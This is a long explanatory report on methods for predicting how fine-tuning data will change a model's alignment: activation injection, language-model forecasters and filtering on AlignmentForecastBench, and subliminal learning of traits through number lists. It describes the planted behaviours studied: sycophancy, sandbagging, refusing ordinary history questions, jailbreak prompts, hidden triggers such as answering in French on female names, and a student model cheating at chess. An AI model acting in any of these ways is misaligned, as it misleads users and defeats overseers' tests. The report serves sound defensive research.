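The forecast is the share of answers that show the behaviour in question, such as naming a panda as the model's favourite animal.

This is a form of steering, but the vector differs from a persona direction because nothing is subtracted from the average. The auditor doesn't have to write contrasting instructions or generate the model's own answers for comparison. The disadvantage is that the average includes whatever the dataset shares with all other text.

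A simplified example suggests why a model can fail to respond to the question when the injection is strong. The dataset's average activation can be written as m + d, where m is common to all text and d is specific to the dataset, and the activation for a test question as m + q. Injecting the average at strength α = 1 gives 2m + q + d. Models rescale their activations before using them in each layer, so the effect is roughly that of m + (q + d)/2, an even mix of the question and the dataset. At α = 3, the mix is one part question to three parts dataset. The real method is more complicated because it injects at every layer. In the experiments, Qwen3-14B produced repetitive nonsense at strengths of about 3.

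### Why it might resemble fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, whereas injection changes only its activations. *Why Steering Works* (2026) describes both as adding something to the output of a layer. If a layer computes Wh + b, and training changes W by ΔW and b by Δb, the new output is:

(W + ΔW)h + (b + Δb) = (Wh + b) + (ΔW·h + Δb)

The last bracket is the shift that training causes. This shift depends on the input h, while steering adds the same vector for every input. Steering can therefore approximate fine-tuning only to the extent that the shift is constant across inputs.

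Training a LoRA on narrow data often shifts the model's activations in roughly the same direction, whatever the text. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a single layer of Gemma 3 12B on tasks such as always choosing the risky option. They tested 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, and found that the vectors the LoRA added to the activations almost all lay along the same line. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found a similar constant shift in 33 narrowly fine-tuned models. Steering with it produced text resembling the training data, even when the prompt was about something else.

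It is less clear that the dataset's average activation points in the direction of this shift. In one task, Gemma had to work out which real city a codename such as "City 12345" stood for. If the city is London, the obvious guess at the learned vector is the activation for "London" minus the activation for the codename. Steering with this vector worked in early layers, but the learned vector was usually very different. Several vectors can apparently have the same effect, so injecting an average might work without matching what training does inside the model.

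Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, provide closer support. They instructed a model to love a particular animal, had it write lists of numbers, and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the lists. Training shifted the copy's activations in nearly the same direction as the instruction had shifted the original model's. Across 16 animals, steering the original model along the instruction's direction also predicted well which preferences the copy would acquire (rank correlation 0.75 in Qwen2.5-7B).

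However, an auditor who has only the dataset cannot compute that direction, because it was the difference between activations with and without the instruction. The effect also depended on LoRA, since full fine-tuning did not pass on the preferences in any of the three models tested. Wang, Xu and colleagues used LoRA for their experiments on preferences but full fine-tuning for those on safety, where there is less reason to expect a constant shift.

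### Forecasting four preferences

The researchers tested the method on data that passes on a preference without mentioning it, an effect known as subliminal learning. The panda dataset consists of number lists written by a model that had been told to love pandas. The datasets for New York City, Ronald Reagan and the UK come from *Subliminal learning across models*, an online post by draganover and colleagues. For these three, Gemma 3 12B wrote short answers to ordinary instructions while trying to express love for the subject, and filters removed any answer that seemed to refer to it.

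Wang, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on each dataset, then asked the model for its favourite animal, leader or place. The table shows how often its responses mentioned the target.

| Target | Before training | After training | Predicted | Actual change (points) | Predicted change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% | +16.6 | +12.4 |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% | −72.4 | +7.2 |
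| Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% | +89.0 | +12.6 |
| UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% | +5.8 | +7.6 |

The predicted changes are all between 7 and 13 points, while the actual changes range from −72 to +89, so the forecasts for pandas and the UK may be close only because the true changes happened to be moderate. An auditor would have expected the panda and Reagan datasets to have similar effects, but the panda dataset made the preference about twice as common and the Reagan dataset made it nearly universal. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the method predicted a panda preference of 23.2%, but the rate after training was 63.4%.

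The New York result is partly due to how the rate was measured. In draganover and colleagues' experiments, models hardly ever named New York before training. The starting rate in the later study was 75.8%, probably because it included mentions in Qwen3's written reasoning, where the model may consider New York and then choose somewhere else. Training on a control dataset of ordinary short answers lowered the rate even further, to 0.8%. Most of the fall therefore had nothing to do with a hidden preference, and may have happened because the model learned from the short answers to reason less before replying.

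The New York dataset did increase mentions compared with the control, from 0.8% to 3.4%. The method may have detected a real preference but missed a much larger effect of the data's format. That would still mislead a developer who wanted to know how the trained model would behave.

There is some direct evidence that the activations contain the hidden preference. The researchers took 200 rows each from the New York and control datasets and converted the activations at several positions into probabilities for the next word. "New York City" was about equally likely in both datasets at the second token, but became more likely in the New York data later in the rows. However, this test compares two datasets using a name known in advance, whereas the forecasting method injects one dataset's average activation without subtracting the other's.

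### How the researchers chose the forecasts

For each published prediction, the researchers tried strengths from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, so the predictions are not blind forecasts. They describe the chosen strength as the one that brought out the behaviour most while keeping the model's answers coherent. An auditor could apply such a rule before training, but it biases predictions upward. A strength of zero leaves the model unchanged, so if the highest coherent result is always chosen, the prediction can never fall below the starting rate, and the method could not have predicted the drop in mentions of New York.

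Getting three directions out of four right is therefore weak evidence. Someone who predicted an increase every time would have done equally well.

The researchers also recorded a forecast as zero change when it differed from the starting rate by less than a threshold, which varied with the model and task. All four forecasts for the control datasets appear as zero change, which suggests that the method can distinguish these datasets from the biased data. But without the original numbers, readers cannot tell how close the controls came to a false alarm. For New York, the method also missed the control dataset's 75-point effect.

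Two simpler checks, a keyword search and a review by GPT-4o, found nothing in any of the datasets. Similar filters had already removed the rows that these checks would catch, so the comparison was bound to favour injection.

### Forecasting harmful answers

The method predicted safety less well. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on two sets of 100 harmless instructions, one with safety-related topics and one without, and on the secure and insecure code from the emergent misalignment experiments. They then measured how often the model gave unsafe answers to 200 prompts designed to get around its safeguards. Before training, the rate was 40.75%.

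| Training data | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions with safety topics | 41.85% | 47.25% |
| Instructions without safety topics | 44.85% | 52.10% |
| Secure code | 47.85% | 45.05% |
| Insecure code | 45.40% | 44.85% |

All four forecasts correctly predicted an increase, though the first actual increase is small enough to be sampling error. The method ranked the datasets poorly, predicting that both instruction datasets would do more damage than either code dataset when the opposite happened.

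The insecure code does not stand out in either the actual or the predicted rates, and training on the secure code made the model slightly less safe. This is consistent with the original experiments, in which the model still refused most harmful requests and its misalignment appeared in answers to ordinary questions. The injection method has not yet been tested on such questions, so its results are little evidence of whether it can predict emergent misalignment.

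The researchers also reported how their forecasts changed with the strength of the injection, including negative strengths, which subtract the dataset's average.

| Behaviour and data | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming Reagan, 4 examples | 5.6% | 6.8% | 9.4% | 15.6% | 17.6% | 0.0% | 98.4% |
| Naming Reagan, 256 examples | 3.0% | 5.8% | 9.4% | 16.6% | 17.6% | 10.0% | 98.4% |
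| Unsafe answers, safety topics | 48.0% | 46.0% | 40.75% | 43.25% | 47.25% | 0.5% | 41.85% |
| Unsafe answers, no safety topics | 40.35% | 41.0% | 40.75% | 46.9% | 52.1% | 1.1% | 44.85% |

In the Reagan results, adding the average made the preference more common and subtracting the average made it less common, as hoped. But for the instructions with safety topics, both adding and subtracting the average made the model less safe. Part of the predicted increase may therefore come from disturbing the model's activations, regardless of what the data contains. A fixed strength of 1 would have given more accurate forecasts for both instruction datasets than the strengths the researchers selected.

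### Cost and the amount of data needed

On one A100 GPU, forecasting took 449 seconds for Qwen3-14B on the panda data and 459 on the New York data, compared with 2,519 and 1,708 seconds for LoRA fine-tuning. The difference was larger for Gemma 3 12B, where forecasting took about 700 seconds and fine-tuning took 5,600 to 7,400. These fine-tuning runs were short enough that a developer could train the model and test it instead. Forecasting would be more useful before a long run, particularly if a small sample of the data is enough to compute the average.

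The Reagan results suggest that a small sample might be enough. Four examples gave nearly the same forecasts as 256, although the full dataset has 8,747. Using projections instead of injection, *where do llm values come from* found that 1% of a dataset was enough to predict which of a model's values would rise or fall relative to others. Those predictions also failed to give the absolute size of the changes. The Reagan forecasts could be stable because every row carries a little of the preference, or because the average mostly reflects the short-answer format. Injecting four control examples at the same strengths would help distinguish these explanations.

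Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the small sample worked partly because every row came from the biased dataset. They did not test mixtures of biased and ordinary data. If only a tenth of the rows carried the preference, the average would be roughly m + 0.1d. The auditor would then need ten times the strength to inject the same amount of d, and the model becomes incoherent well below that strength. Random samples of four rows would also often contain no biased rows.

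Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated pretraining data into the fine-tuning set mostly removed the constant shift in activations. Dubiński and colleagues found that the misbehaviour can still appear on certain prompts after mixing, so injecting an average while asking standard questions could easily miss it.

### What a blind test would require

For a blind test, the researchers would have to choose the strength, layers and threshold using one group of models and datasets, then record forecasts for a different group before training those models on those datasets. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of split to test forecasts by language models, holding out the five most capable target models and some of the datasets. It does not test injection, because injection requires access to activations, which outside researchers do not have for proprietary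 models such as GPT-4.1.

Their definition of a change would also help. It counts a behaviour as increased only if the rise is statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model. Researchers testing injection should also score decreases and publish every forecast without rounding small ones to zero. The harmless datasets should match the suspect ones in length and format, which would have exposed the problem with New York.

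The test should also use every question with every dataset. Wang, Xu and colleagues report how the Reagan data affects answers about leaders, but an auditor wouldn't know to ask about leaders. If injecting the Reagan data also made the model name pandas and New York more often, the forecast would not identify what the model would learn from the data. In some of the datasets, only a small share of rows should carry the trait.

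Injection would then need to predict better than simple alternatives, such as always predicting an increase, injecting the difference between the suspect and control averages, or doing a brief training run. A forecast for Qwen3-14B took between a sixth and a quarter of the time needed for fine-tuning, so the researchers could instead spend that time training the model on part of the data and measure which way its answers had begun to change.

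## Language models that read the data and forecast the result

A language model can read a dataset and estimate what training on it would do, without a trial run or access to the target model's activations. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen and colleagues tested this on more than 5,000 questions. Leading language models did little better than guessing when asked only for a probability. A small statistical model that combined a language model's assessment of the data with the results of earlier training runs did considerably better.

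### The questions in AlignmentForecastBench

Each question in the AlignmentForecastBench benchmark specifies a target model, a dataset and a failure mode, which is a type of misbehaviour such as sycophancy or resisting shutdown. The forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will increase that misbehaviour. The benchmark covers 17 target models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, but the researchers did not train every model on every dataset.

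Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 answers that show one failure mode in one field. In the finance dataset, the assistant predicts a 15% downturn without admitting any uncertainty. In the history dataset, it refuses ordinary questions about the Renaissance, calling the subject too sensitive. GPT-4o wrote the answers, and GPT-5 confirmed that each one showed the intended fault and that a safety reviewer would probably not flag it. Six datasets of accurate questions and answers are harmless controls. The other 16 come from two public collections, UltraChat and the example answers in Dolci, and flawed rows make up 0% to 50% of the data.

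Chen and colleagues measured each failure mode with 200 multiple-choice questions. In one question, a user asks whether putting all their savings into high-risk investments is a bold and smart move. Three of the answers urge caution, and the fourth, the misaligned one, praises the user's instinct. The target model answered every question 20 times, and its score was the share of times it picked the misaligned answer. The researchers discarded a question if any of three leading models picked the misaligned answer more than 20% of the time, since this suggested the question was ambiguous.

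### What counts as an increase

A case counts as positive only if the rise in misaligned answers is statistically significant, in a test that pairs the model's results on each question before and after training, and also exceeds a threshold for harmless drift:

threshold = m + K · s

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the change in that failure mode after training on the six harmless datasets. The researchers chose K for each model so that no more than about 5% of harmless cases would count as positive. Suppose harmless training raises a model's sycophancy score by 0.5 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and K is 2. A dataset would then count as positive only if it raised the score by more than 1.3 percentage points.

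The threshold is needed because, with 200 questions, a rise of half a point can be statistically significant. But some models hardly change after harmless training, so their thresholds are close to zero. Excluding the harmless datasets, the rise was less than one point in about 15% of the positive cases. A positive label therefore means training had a detectable effect, which may be too small to matter to a user.

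Each case in the main test paired one of the five held-out models, which include GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, with one of nine held-out datasets. This setup mimics the situation of a developer who has results from older models and wants a forecast for a new model and new data. Of the 426 cases, 95 were positive.

However, the new models were fairly similar to the old ones. GPT-4.1 scores 26 on the capability index the researchers used, and GPT-4.1 mini, one of the models used to build the forecaster, scores 23. The held-out datasets also contained only two kinds of planted fault, sycophancy and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). The rest were harmless or unaltered.

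### Asking a language model directly

In the simplest method, a language model reads 100 rows of the dataset, a definition of the failure mode and ten sample questions. It also reads a description of the target model, including how often that model picked the misaligned answer before training. It replies with a single probability.

The researchers asked 17 leading models to read the data and forecast the result. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.653, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. Newer models were not clearly better. When the researchers resampled the test cases so that half were positive, GPT-5.6 Sol classified 48.8% of them correctly and Claude Fable 5 51.0%, about the same as chance.

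Language models can still anticipate some effects of training. In a different task, where guessing would give 50%, Ye and colleagues found that a leading model was right 86% of the time and machine-learning researchers 63%. In AlignmentForecastBench, forecasters had to predict whether a change would pass a particular threshold. They knew the rule for calculating the threshold but not its value. Calculating it would have required six training runs on the target model, which an auditor forecasting before training would not normally have.

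When the target models forecast how training would change them, their AUROC was 0.448, slightly worse than chance. Chen and colleagues caution that this may reflect the difficulty of forecasting in general rather than a lack of self-knowledge, because the target models were weaker than the other forecasters. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that training a model to predict its own behaviour improves its predictions but also changes that behaviour.

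Evidence from other training runs helped much more. The researchers gave three leading models a table showing how weaker models had changed after training on the same dataset. The leading models' AUROC rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76, and most of the gain came from the first weaker model in the table. To get this evidence for a new dataset, though, an auditor would have to fine-tune at least one weaker model.

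Chen and colleagues also trained an open model, Inkling, on the outcomes of past cases, which raised its AUROC from 0.553 to 0.682. *Forecasting Research Success Through Learned Comparison of Scientific Ideas* found a similar benefit in predicting which of two research ideas would work better. Small models trained on past results were right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without that training.

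Teaching Inkling to reason before giving a forecast did not help (AUROC 0.542). The researchers trained it only on reasoning that ended in a reasonably accurate forecast. Because Inkling rarely predicted an increase, this filter kept examples for 87% of the negative cases but only 34% of the positive ones. The unbalanced training set, rather than reasoning itself, may have caused the failure.

### Combining four signals

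Chen and colleagues' best method, the decomposed forecaster, divides the question into parts. GPT-5 first acts as an auditor. It can sample rows, search for words and count them, and it usually reads 100 to 200 of the 1,000 rows. It then writes a report of at most 200 words on any harmful patterns. It is not told the target model or the failure mode. For the sycophantic business advice, the auditor reported that nearly every answer endorsed the user's premise, and that most surrounded a mild warning with praise.

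Gemini 2.5 Pro reads this report, some of the rows and the definition of a failure mode. It scores from 0 to 100 how coherently and deliberately the data pushes the model towards that failure mode, and the researchers average five such scores. The forecaster then uses four signals:

- α, the failure mode's base rate, is how often it increased in earlier training runs on other datasets.
- γ is the average score for how coherently this dataset pushes towards this failure mode.
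- B, the dataset's broadest push towards misbehaviour, is its highest γ across all the failure modes.
- b is how often the target model picked the misaligned answer before training.

Logistic regression, a standard method for turning several measurements into a probability, combines them:

log odds = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b

Each signal in this formula is measured in standard deviations from its average in the training cases. If all four are average, the log odds are −1.97, or a probability of 12%. If γ and B are each one standard deviation above average, the log odds rise to −0.07 and the probability to 48%. If α is also one standard deviation above average, meaning that the failure mode increases unusually often, the probability rises to 71%.

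On the held-out cases, the decomposed forecaster achieved an AUROC of 0.801 and classified 69.7% of cases correctly in the balanced test. Its Brier score, the mean squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, was 0.134. Lower is better, but the number means little without a comparison. An auditor who always forecast 22%, roughly the share of positive cases, would miss by 0.78 in 95 cases and by 0.22 in the other 331:

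(95 × 0.78² + 331 × 0.22²) / 426 ≈ 0.173

The decomposed forecaster removes a little over a fifth of that error. Some of the other methods look worse in this comparison than they do by AUROC.

| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 22% | 0.500 | 0.173 |
| Inkling, before training | 0.553 | 0.190 |
| Inkling, trained on past outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four signals | 0.785 | 0.206 |
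| Decomposed forecaster | 0.801 | 0.134 |

With the same four signals, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the regression, but its probabilities were so far off that always forecasting 22% would have given a better Brier score. The regression was fitted to past cases, so its probabilities reflected how often an increase follows a particular set of signals, including the effect of the threshold, which GPT-5.6 Sol was not given.

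The result does not seem to depend on a lucky choice of held-out cases. When Chen and colleagues repeated the procedure with 200 random divisions of the models and datasets, the median AUROC was 0.82 and the scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.90. An auditor should therefore expect accuracy to vary with the models and data. Collecting more training runs of the same kind would probably not help much, because performance levelled off at about 1,000 cases.

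### Which signals carry the forecast

B has by far the largest weight in the formula, but the forecaster performs about as well without it. Removing B and refitting the regression raised the AUROC slightly, from 0.797 to 0.809. (The full forecaster scores 0.797 rather than 0.801 in these comparisons because the researchers fitted it on slightly less data.) B and γ come from the same scores and are almost perfectly correlated (0.97), so either can replace the other. This correlation also explains the negative weight on γ, which does not mean that a coherent push towards a failure mode makes that failure less likely.

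The base rate α was the only signal whose removal lowered the AUROC substantially, to 0.655. On its own, α scored 0.713, higher than any language model simply asked for a forecast. But α is the same for every dataset, so it can't help an auditor choose between two of them. The next comparison therefore uses AUROCs calculated separately within each failure mode and within each dataset.

| Signals | All cases | Within a failure mode | Within a dataset |
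|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0.713 | 0.500 | 0.824 |
| α and b | 0.736 | 0.700 | 0.841 |
| α, b and B | 0.802 | 0.800 | 0.842 |
| All four | 0.797 | 0.792 | 0.841 |

Reading the data improves the ranking of datasets within a failure mode from 0.700 to about 0.800. For a given target model and failure mode, α and b are fixed, so only the signals from the text can distinguish one dataset from another. But reading the text adds essentially nothing beyond α and b to the ranking of failure modes within a dataset. The forecaster can use the text to identify a dangerous dataset, but its predictions of which failure modes will increase are based mostly on which ones usually increase.

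The forecaster also has little information about the target model, since b is the only signal that differs between models trained on the same data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* trained eight open models on the same 13 datasets and measured how much their behaviour changed, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible behaviour). The average change was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen's figure may partly reflect its unusual architecture, which LoRA changes less than it changes the others. A forecaster that hardly distinguishes between models would still give similar warnings for Ministral and Gemma.

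Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when they divided the variation in their own training outcomes. Differences between datasets accounted for about 33% and differences between models for 19%. Another 40% depended on the particular combination of model and dataset, although this figure includes random noise.

Across the datasets, B had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of failure modes that increased after training, and datasets that increased one failure mode usually increased several. Both findings fit the persona account, in which answers with one fault lead the model to adopt a character with many faults.

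B could simply measure how bad a dataset is, so the correlation does not establish that explanation. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 leading models in 904 scenarios and found that models that scored high in one area of alignment, such as honesty, tended to score high in others. Failure modes may therefore rise together for reasons unrelated to a character selected by the data. The distance measure that Li and colleagues used also predicted where misalignment would appear, without taking character into account.

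### Filtering data with the forecasts

The researchers then tried cleaning a dataset with the forecasts. In each round, the forecaster estimates the risk of every failure mode and explains which patterns in the data cause it. A language-model classifier uses this explanation to find and remove rows that show the behaviour. The process stops when no failure mode has a higher forecast risk than it would for harmless data.

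The forecasts helped the classifier find bad rows. In a test dataset, half the rows were harmless, a quarter contained sycophantic business advice and a quarter contained sandbagging in coding tasks. Without the forecasts, the classifier found only 2% of the sandbagging rows. This was partly because its instructions described overconfidence better than underperformance. Neutral wording raised the share to 9%. With the forecasts, the classifier found 21%.

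For a more realistic test, Chen and colleagues filtered 1,000 UltraChat conversations that had already passed a content-moderation check. Forecast-based filtering removed 244 of them, and the classifier without forecasts removed 109. They then fine-tuned four models on each version and measured how much more often the models picked misaligned answers than before training. Forecast-based filtering gave the smallest increase on three models and tied with the classifier without forecasts on the fourth.

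Removing rows also shrinks the dataset, so for another comparison the researchers deleted 244 rows at random. The table shows the average increase in misaligned answers, in percentage points.

| Target model | No filtering | Forecast-based filtering | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

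Forecast-based filtering did better than random removal on two models and worse on GPT-4.1. It did worse on GPT-4.1 again in a repeat where the forecaster selected different rows, and Chen and colleagues have no tested explanation for this.

The random-removal results also suggest that outcomes vary considerably between training runs. Deleting a random quarter of the rows should not normally make a dataset more harmful, yet it doubled the increase in Qwen3.5-4B. That two-point difference is larger than any benefit from filtering in the table. The published error bars omit this variation because the researchers calculated them by resampling the test questions rather than repeating the training.

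When the researchers replaced 100 of the 1,000 conversations with sycophantic business advice, filtering reduced the increase in misaligned answers by 26% in Qwen3.5-4B and by 59% in Nemotron-3 Super. Deleting half the rows at random gave no benefit.

### Multiple-choice answers and open conversation

Because choosing a bad answer from a list is different from writing one, Chen and colleagues also tested the GPT-4.1 models trained on UltraChat with Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic. A researcher gives Petri a short description of a situation to investigate. An auditor model then holds a conversation with the target model in a simulated setting, and a judge model scores the transcript. In this experiment, GPT-5.5 was both the auditor and the judge, and it held 1,500 conversations of up to 30 turns with each fine-tuned model.

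The judge rated how concerning the model's behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 10. The original GPT-4.1 averaged 2.82, and fine-tuning raised the average by the following amounts:

| Version of UltraChat | Increase in concern score |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | +0.13 |
| Filtered by the classifier alone | +0.12 |
| Filtered using forecasts | +0.09 |
| Random half of the rows | +0.21 |

Forecast-based filtering had the lowest figure, but its error bar overlapped the one for unfiltered data. The error bars were also too narrow, because they were calculated as if the 1,500 conversations were independent, when conversations about the same failure mode tend to get similar scores. Once the researchers allowed for this, none of the four fine-tuned models differed reliably from the original GPT-4.1, so the audit did not clearly establish any harm for the filter to reduce. In shorter audits of up to 10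 turns, filtering showed no advantage: the increase was 0.31 with filtering and 0.26 without it.

This contradicts the multiple-choice results less than it seems to. For GPT-4.1, filtering had reduced the increase in misaligned answers by only 0.11 points, and the researchers treat a change of about half a point as too small to matter. A benefit that small would be hard to detect in any conversation.

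A better test would be to audit models whose multiple-choice scores had risen sharply and see whether they also behave worse in conversation. The paper reports open-ended audits only for the UltraChat models, so its AUROC of 0.801 measures how well the forecaster predicts multiple-choice results. The two kinds of test may not agree closely, since Petrova and Burden found that long conversations under pressure reveal tendencies that single questions miss.

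Open-ended tests can also miss changes. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* compared its measurements of eight behaviours with results on the eight open questions from the original work on emergent misalignment. The two methods ranked 21% of dataset pairs in opposite orders. Models trained on insecure code scored zero on the open questions, although their rate of discriminatory answers had risen. Forecasters trained to predict different tests could therefore give opposite answers about which of two datasets is more dangerous, even if each predicts its own test correctly.

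### Data outside the benchmark

Each dataset in AlignmentForecastBench has about 1,000 rows, so an auditor that reads 200 rows sees about a fifth of the data. If a dataset had a million rows and one in a thousand were flawed, a random sample of 200 would have only an 18% chance of including a flawed row. The auditor could search the remaining rows, but only for words it had thought of. It is also unknown whether so few flawed rows would change the model, since the smallest share of flawed rows that Chen and colleagues planted was 10%.

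The experiments cover only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. Preference training would need a forecaster that reads pairs of answers. In reinforcement learning, which Anthropic may have used for its business training, the model produces its own answers during training, so an auditor could examine only the tasks and rewards.

As with a persona direction, someone has to name the failure mode before using the forecaster. Chen and colleagues suggest using B to forecast whether a dataset will cause any misalignment, and testing this by leaving some failure modes out when fitting the regression. That might extend the method to unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, but the old bird names would probably still score low, because they don't push the model towards anything a reader would call misbehaviour.

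Every fault the researchers planted was visible in the text. GPT-5 had confirmed that each flawed answer showed the intended failure, so another language model had a reasonable chance of finding it. But when a model with a preference for pandas writes a list of numbers, the list contains no visible sign of that preference for the auditor to find.

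## Traits carried by data that does not mention them

A language model can pass on a preference or a harmful character to another model through lists of numbers. Alex Cloud, Owain Evans and colleagues reported this effect in July 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Nature published their study in April 2026. Since then, researchers have disputed when the effect occurs and what causes it, and the answers affect whether a screen can detect it.

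### The owl experiment

The experiment starts with two copies of one model, a teacher and a student. The researchers gave the teacher a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) saying that it loved owls, and asked it to continue short sequences of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format, then fine-tuned the student on the remaining answers, without the system prompt. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), GPT-4.1 students mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite.

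Code and written reasoning also passed on traits. When the teacher was misaligned, the student still produced harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations from the teacher's sequences.

Two controls narrow down the explanation. In one, the researchers shuffled the teacher's numbers across its answers, keeping the numbers but destroying their order and their match with the prompts. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) recount in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that this sharply reduced the transfer in GPT-4.1 nano. The signal was therefore not simply a set of owl-related numbers. In the other, the student came from a different base model than the teacher. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls* that the owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. If the sequences had contained a message about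 owls that any capable model could decode, Qwen should have picked up the preference too.

### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about models that start from the same weights. Suppose a small training step towards some trait moves the teacher's weights by Δ. On an unrelated prompt, the teacher's output then changes by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how much each weight affects that output. The student takes a small gradient step of its own to match the teacher's new output. Its weights move by:

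δ = η · JᵀJΔ

Here η sets the size of the step. To compare the student's movement with the teacher's, we take the dot product of the two:

Δ · δ = η · ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change. Δ strengthened the trait in the teacher, so any movement along Δ also strengthens the trait in the student.

In a model with two weights, a and b, suppose the answers to number prompts depend on a + b and the preference for owls depends on a + 3b. Training a teacher to prefer owls moves its weights by (1, 3), which raises its number output by 4. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, a student trained to match that output moves its weights by 0.1 × 4 × (1, 1) = (0.4, 0.4), so its owl preference rises by 0.4 + 3 × 0.4 = 1.6. If a different model's number output depended on a − b instead, the same target would move its weights by (0.4, −0.4),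 and its owl preference would fall by 0.8.

The theorem covers only the student's first step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that it does not guarantee the same agreement once the student's weights have changed. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that a larger change in the teacher gives a clearer signal at first, but that ordinary training may then recover a smaller share of it. The theorem also gives no minimum size for the effect. It applies only by analogy to most of the experiments, because the teacher in them has a system prompt and unchanged weights.

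*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains the need for shared weights differently. It treats a teacher writing numbers as a random network. The link between owls and particular sequences is then an accident of the weights, and only a student with the same weights can recover it. Small edits such as shuffling would destroy such an arbitrary link.

Later experiments show that the effect is much stronger when the teacher and student start from the same model, but that this isn't required. Tang and colleagues used small open models whose developers had pretrained several versions, with different initial weights, data or data order. They fine-tuned thousands of students on numbers generated by teachers with a favourite animal, and counted how many students gave that animal a higher probability than any control student did.

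| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and pretraining data | 37% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different Pythia models was often strongest after long training that also damaged the student model's language ability, so ordinary fine-tuning might produce less transfer.

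The same experiments complicate the shuffling result. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the training data with one drawn at random, weighted only by how often the teacher had begun an answer with it. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. Where frequencies carry the signal, an auditor could detect a difference by comparing the dataset with numbers from the original model, but the comparison would not reveal which animal the teacher preferred.

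### The steering-vector account

Blank and colleagues argue that the student learns a steering vector, because training shifts its activations in nearly the same direction as the system prompt shifts the teacher's. They also tested whether this direction causes the transfer. When they removed it from the teacher's activations but kept the system prompt, training on the teacher's numbers transferred almost none of the preference. When they removed the prompt and steered the teacher along the direction instead, the preference transferred. In the trained student, undoing the shift along the learned direction eliminated more than half of the preference.

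This account explains how meaningless data can carry a trait. Adding a "cat" direction to a model's activations makes it write about cats, but it also slightly changes which numbers the model generates, in ways specific to that model. The filter removes the mentions of cats but leaves the changes to the numbers. A student with the same weights can best reproduce those changes by learning the direction, which then affects its answers about animals too. Blank and colleagues found that students learned even random directions, which had no recognisable effect on their output.

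The account also explains why some preferences don't transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither steering the original Qwen model nor training on the teacher's numbers made it name the animal.

*Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) made the transfer more reliable by steering the teacher with an optimised vector instead of a system prompt. Preferences then passed to students in four model families, including Llama and Phi, where the prompted version had shown little effect. Students also gave more probability to whole false statements, such as that Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple, though the probabilities remained low.

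The account fits more complex traits less well. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen3.6 teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, an arbitrary skill that the student could not have learned in pretraining. The teacher then wrote word lists and answers to ordinary instructions, and the researchers filtered out digits and words related to the task. A student trained on the filtered text predicted the network's outputs with an R² of 0.38, compared with 0.92 for the teacher. The best single steering vector they could find did about as well on inputs within the original range (0.39), but outside that range it reached only 0.11, compared with 0.29 for the student.

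That student learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which contain much more information than the text. A student trained on the text alone learned the format of the answers but scored an R² of zero. Text was enough to teach a simpler skill, counting letters in a phrase, where the student's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 48.8% for the best steering vector.

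Dubiński and colleagues also used probabilities to transfer two kinds of behaviour through number sequences. One student model answered in French on 23.5% of prompts containing a female name and on none of the others. An auditor who tested it only on prompts without female names would have missed this behaviour. Another student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games against a chess engine, up from 10.9% before training.

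### Whether the effect depends on LoRA

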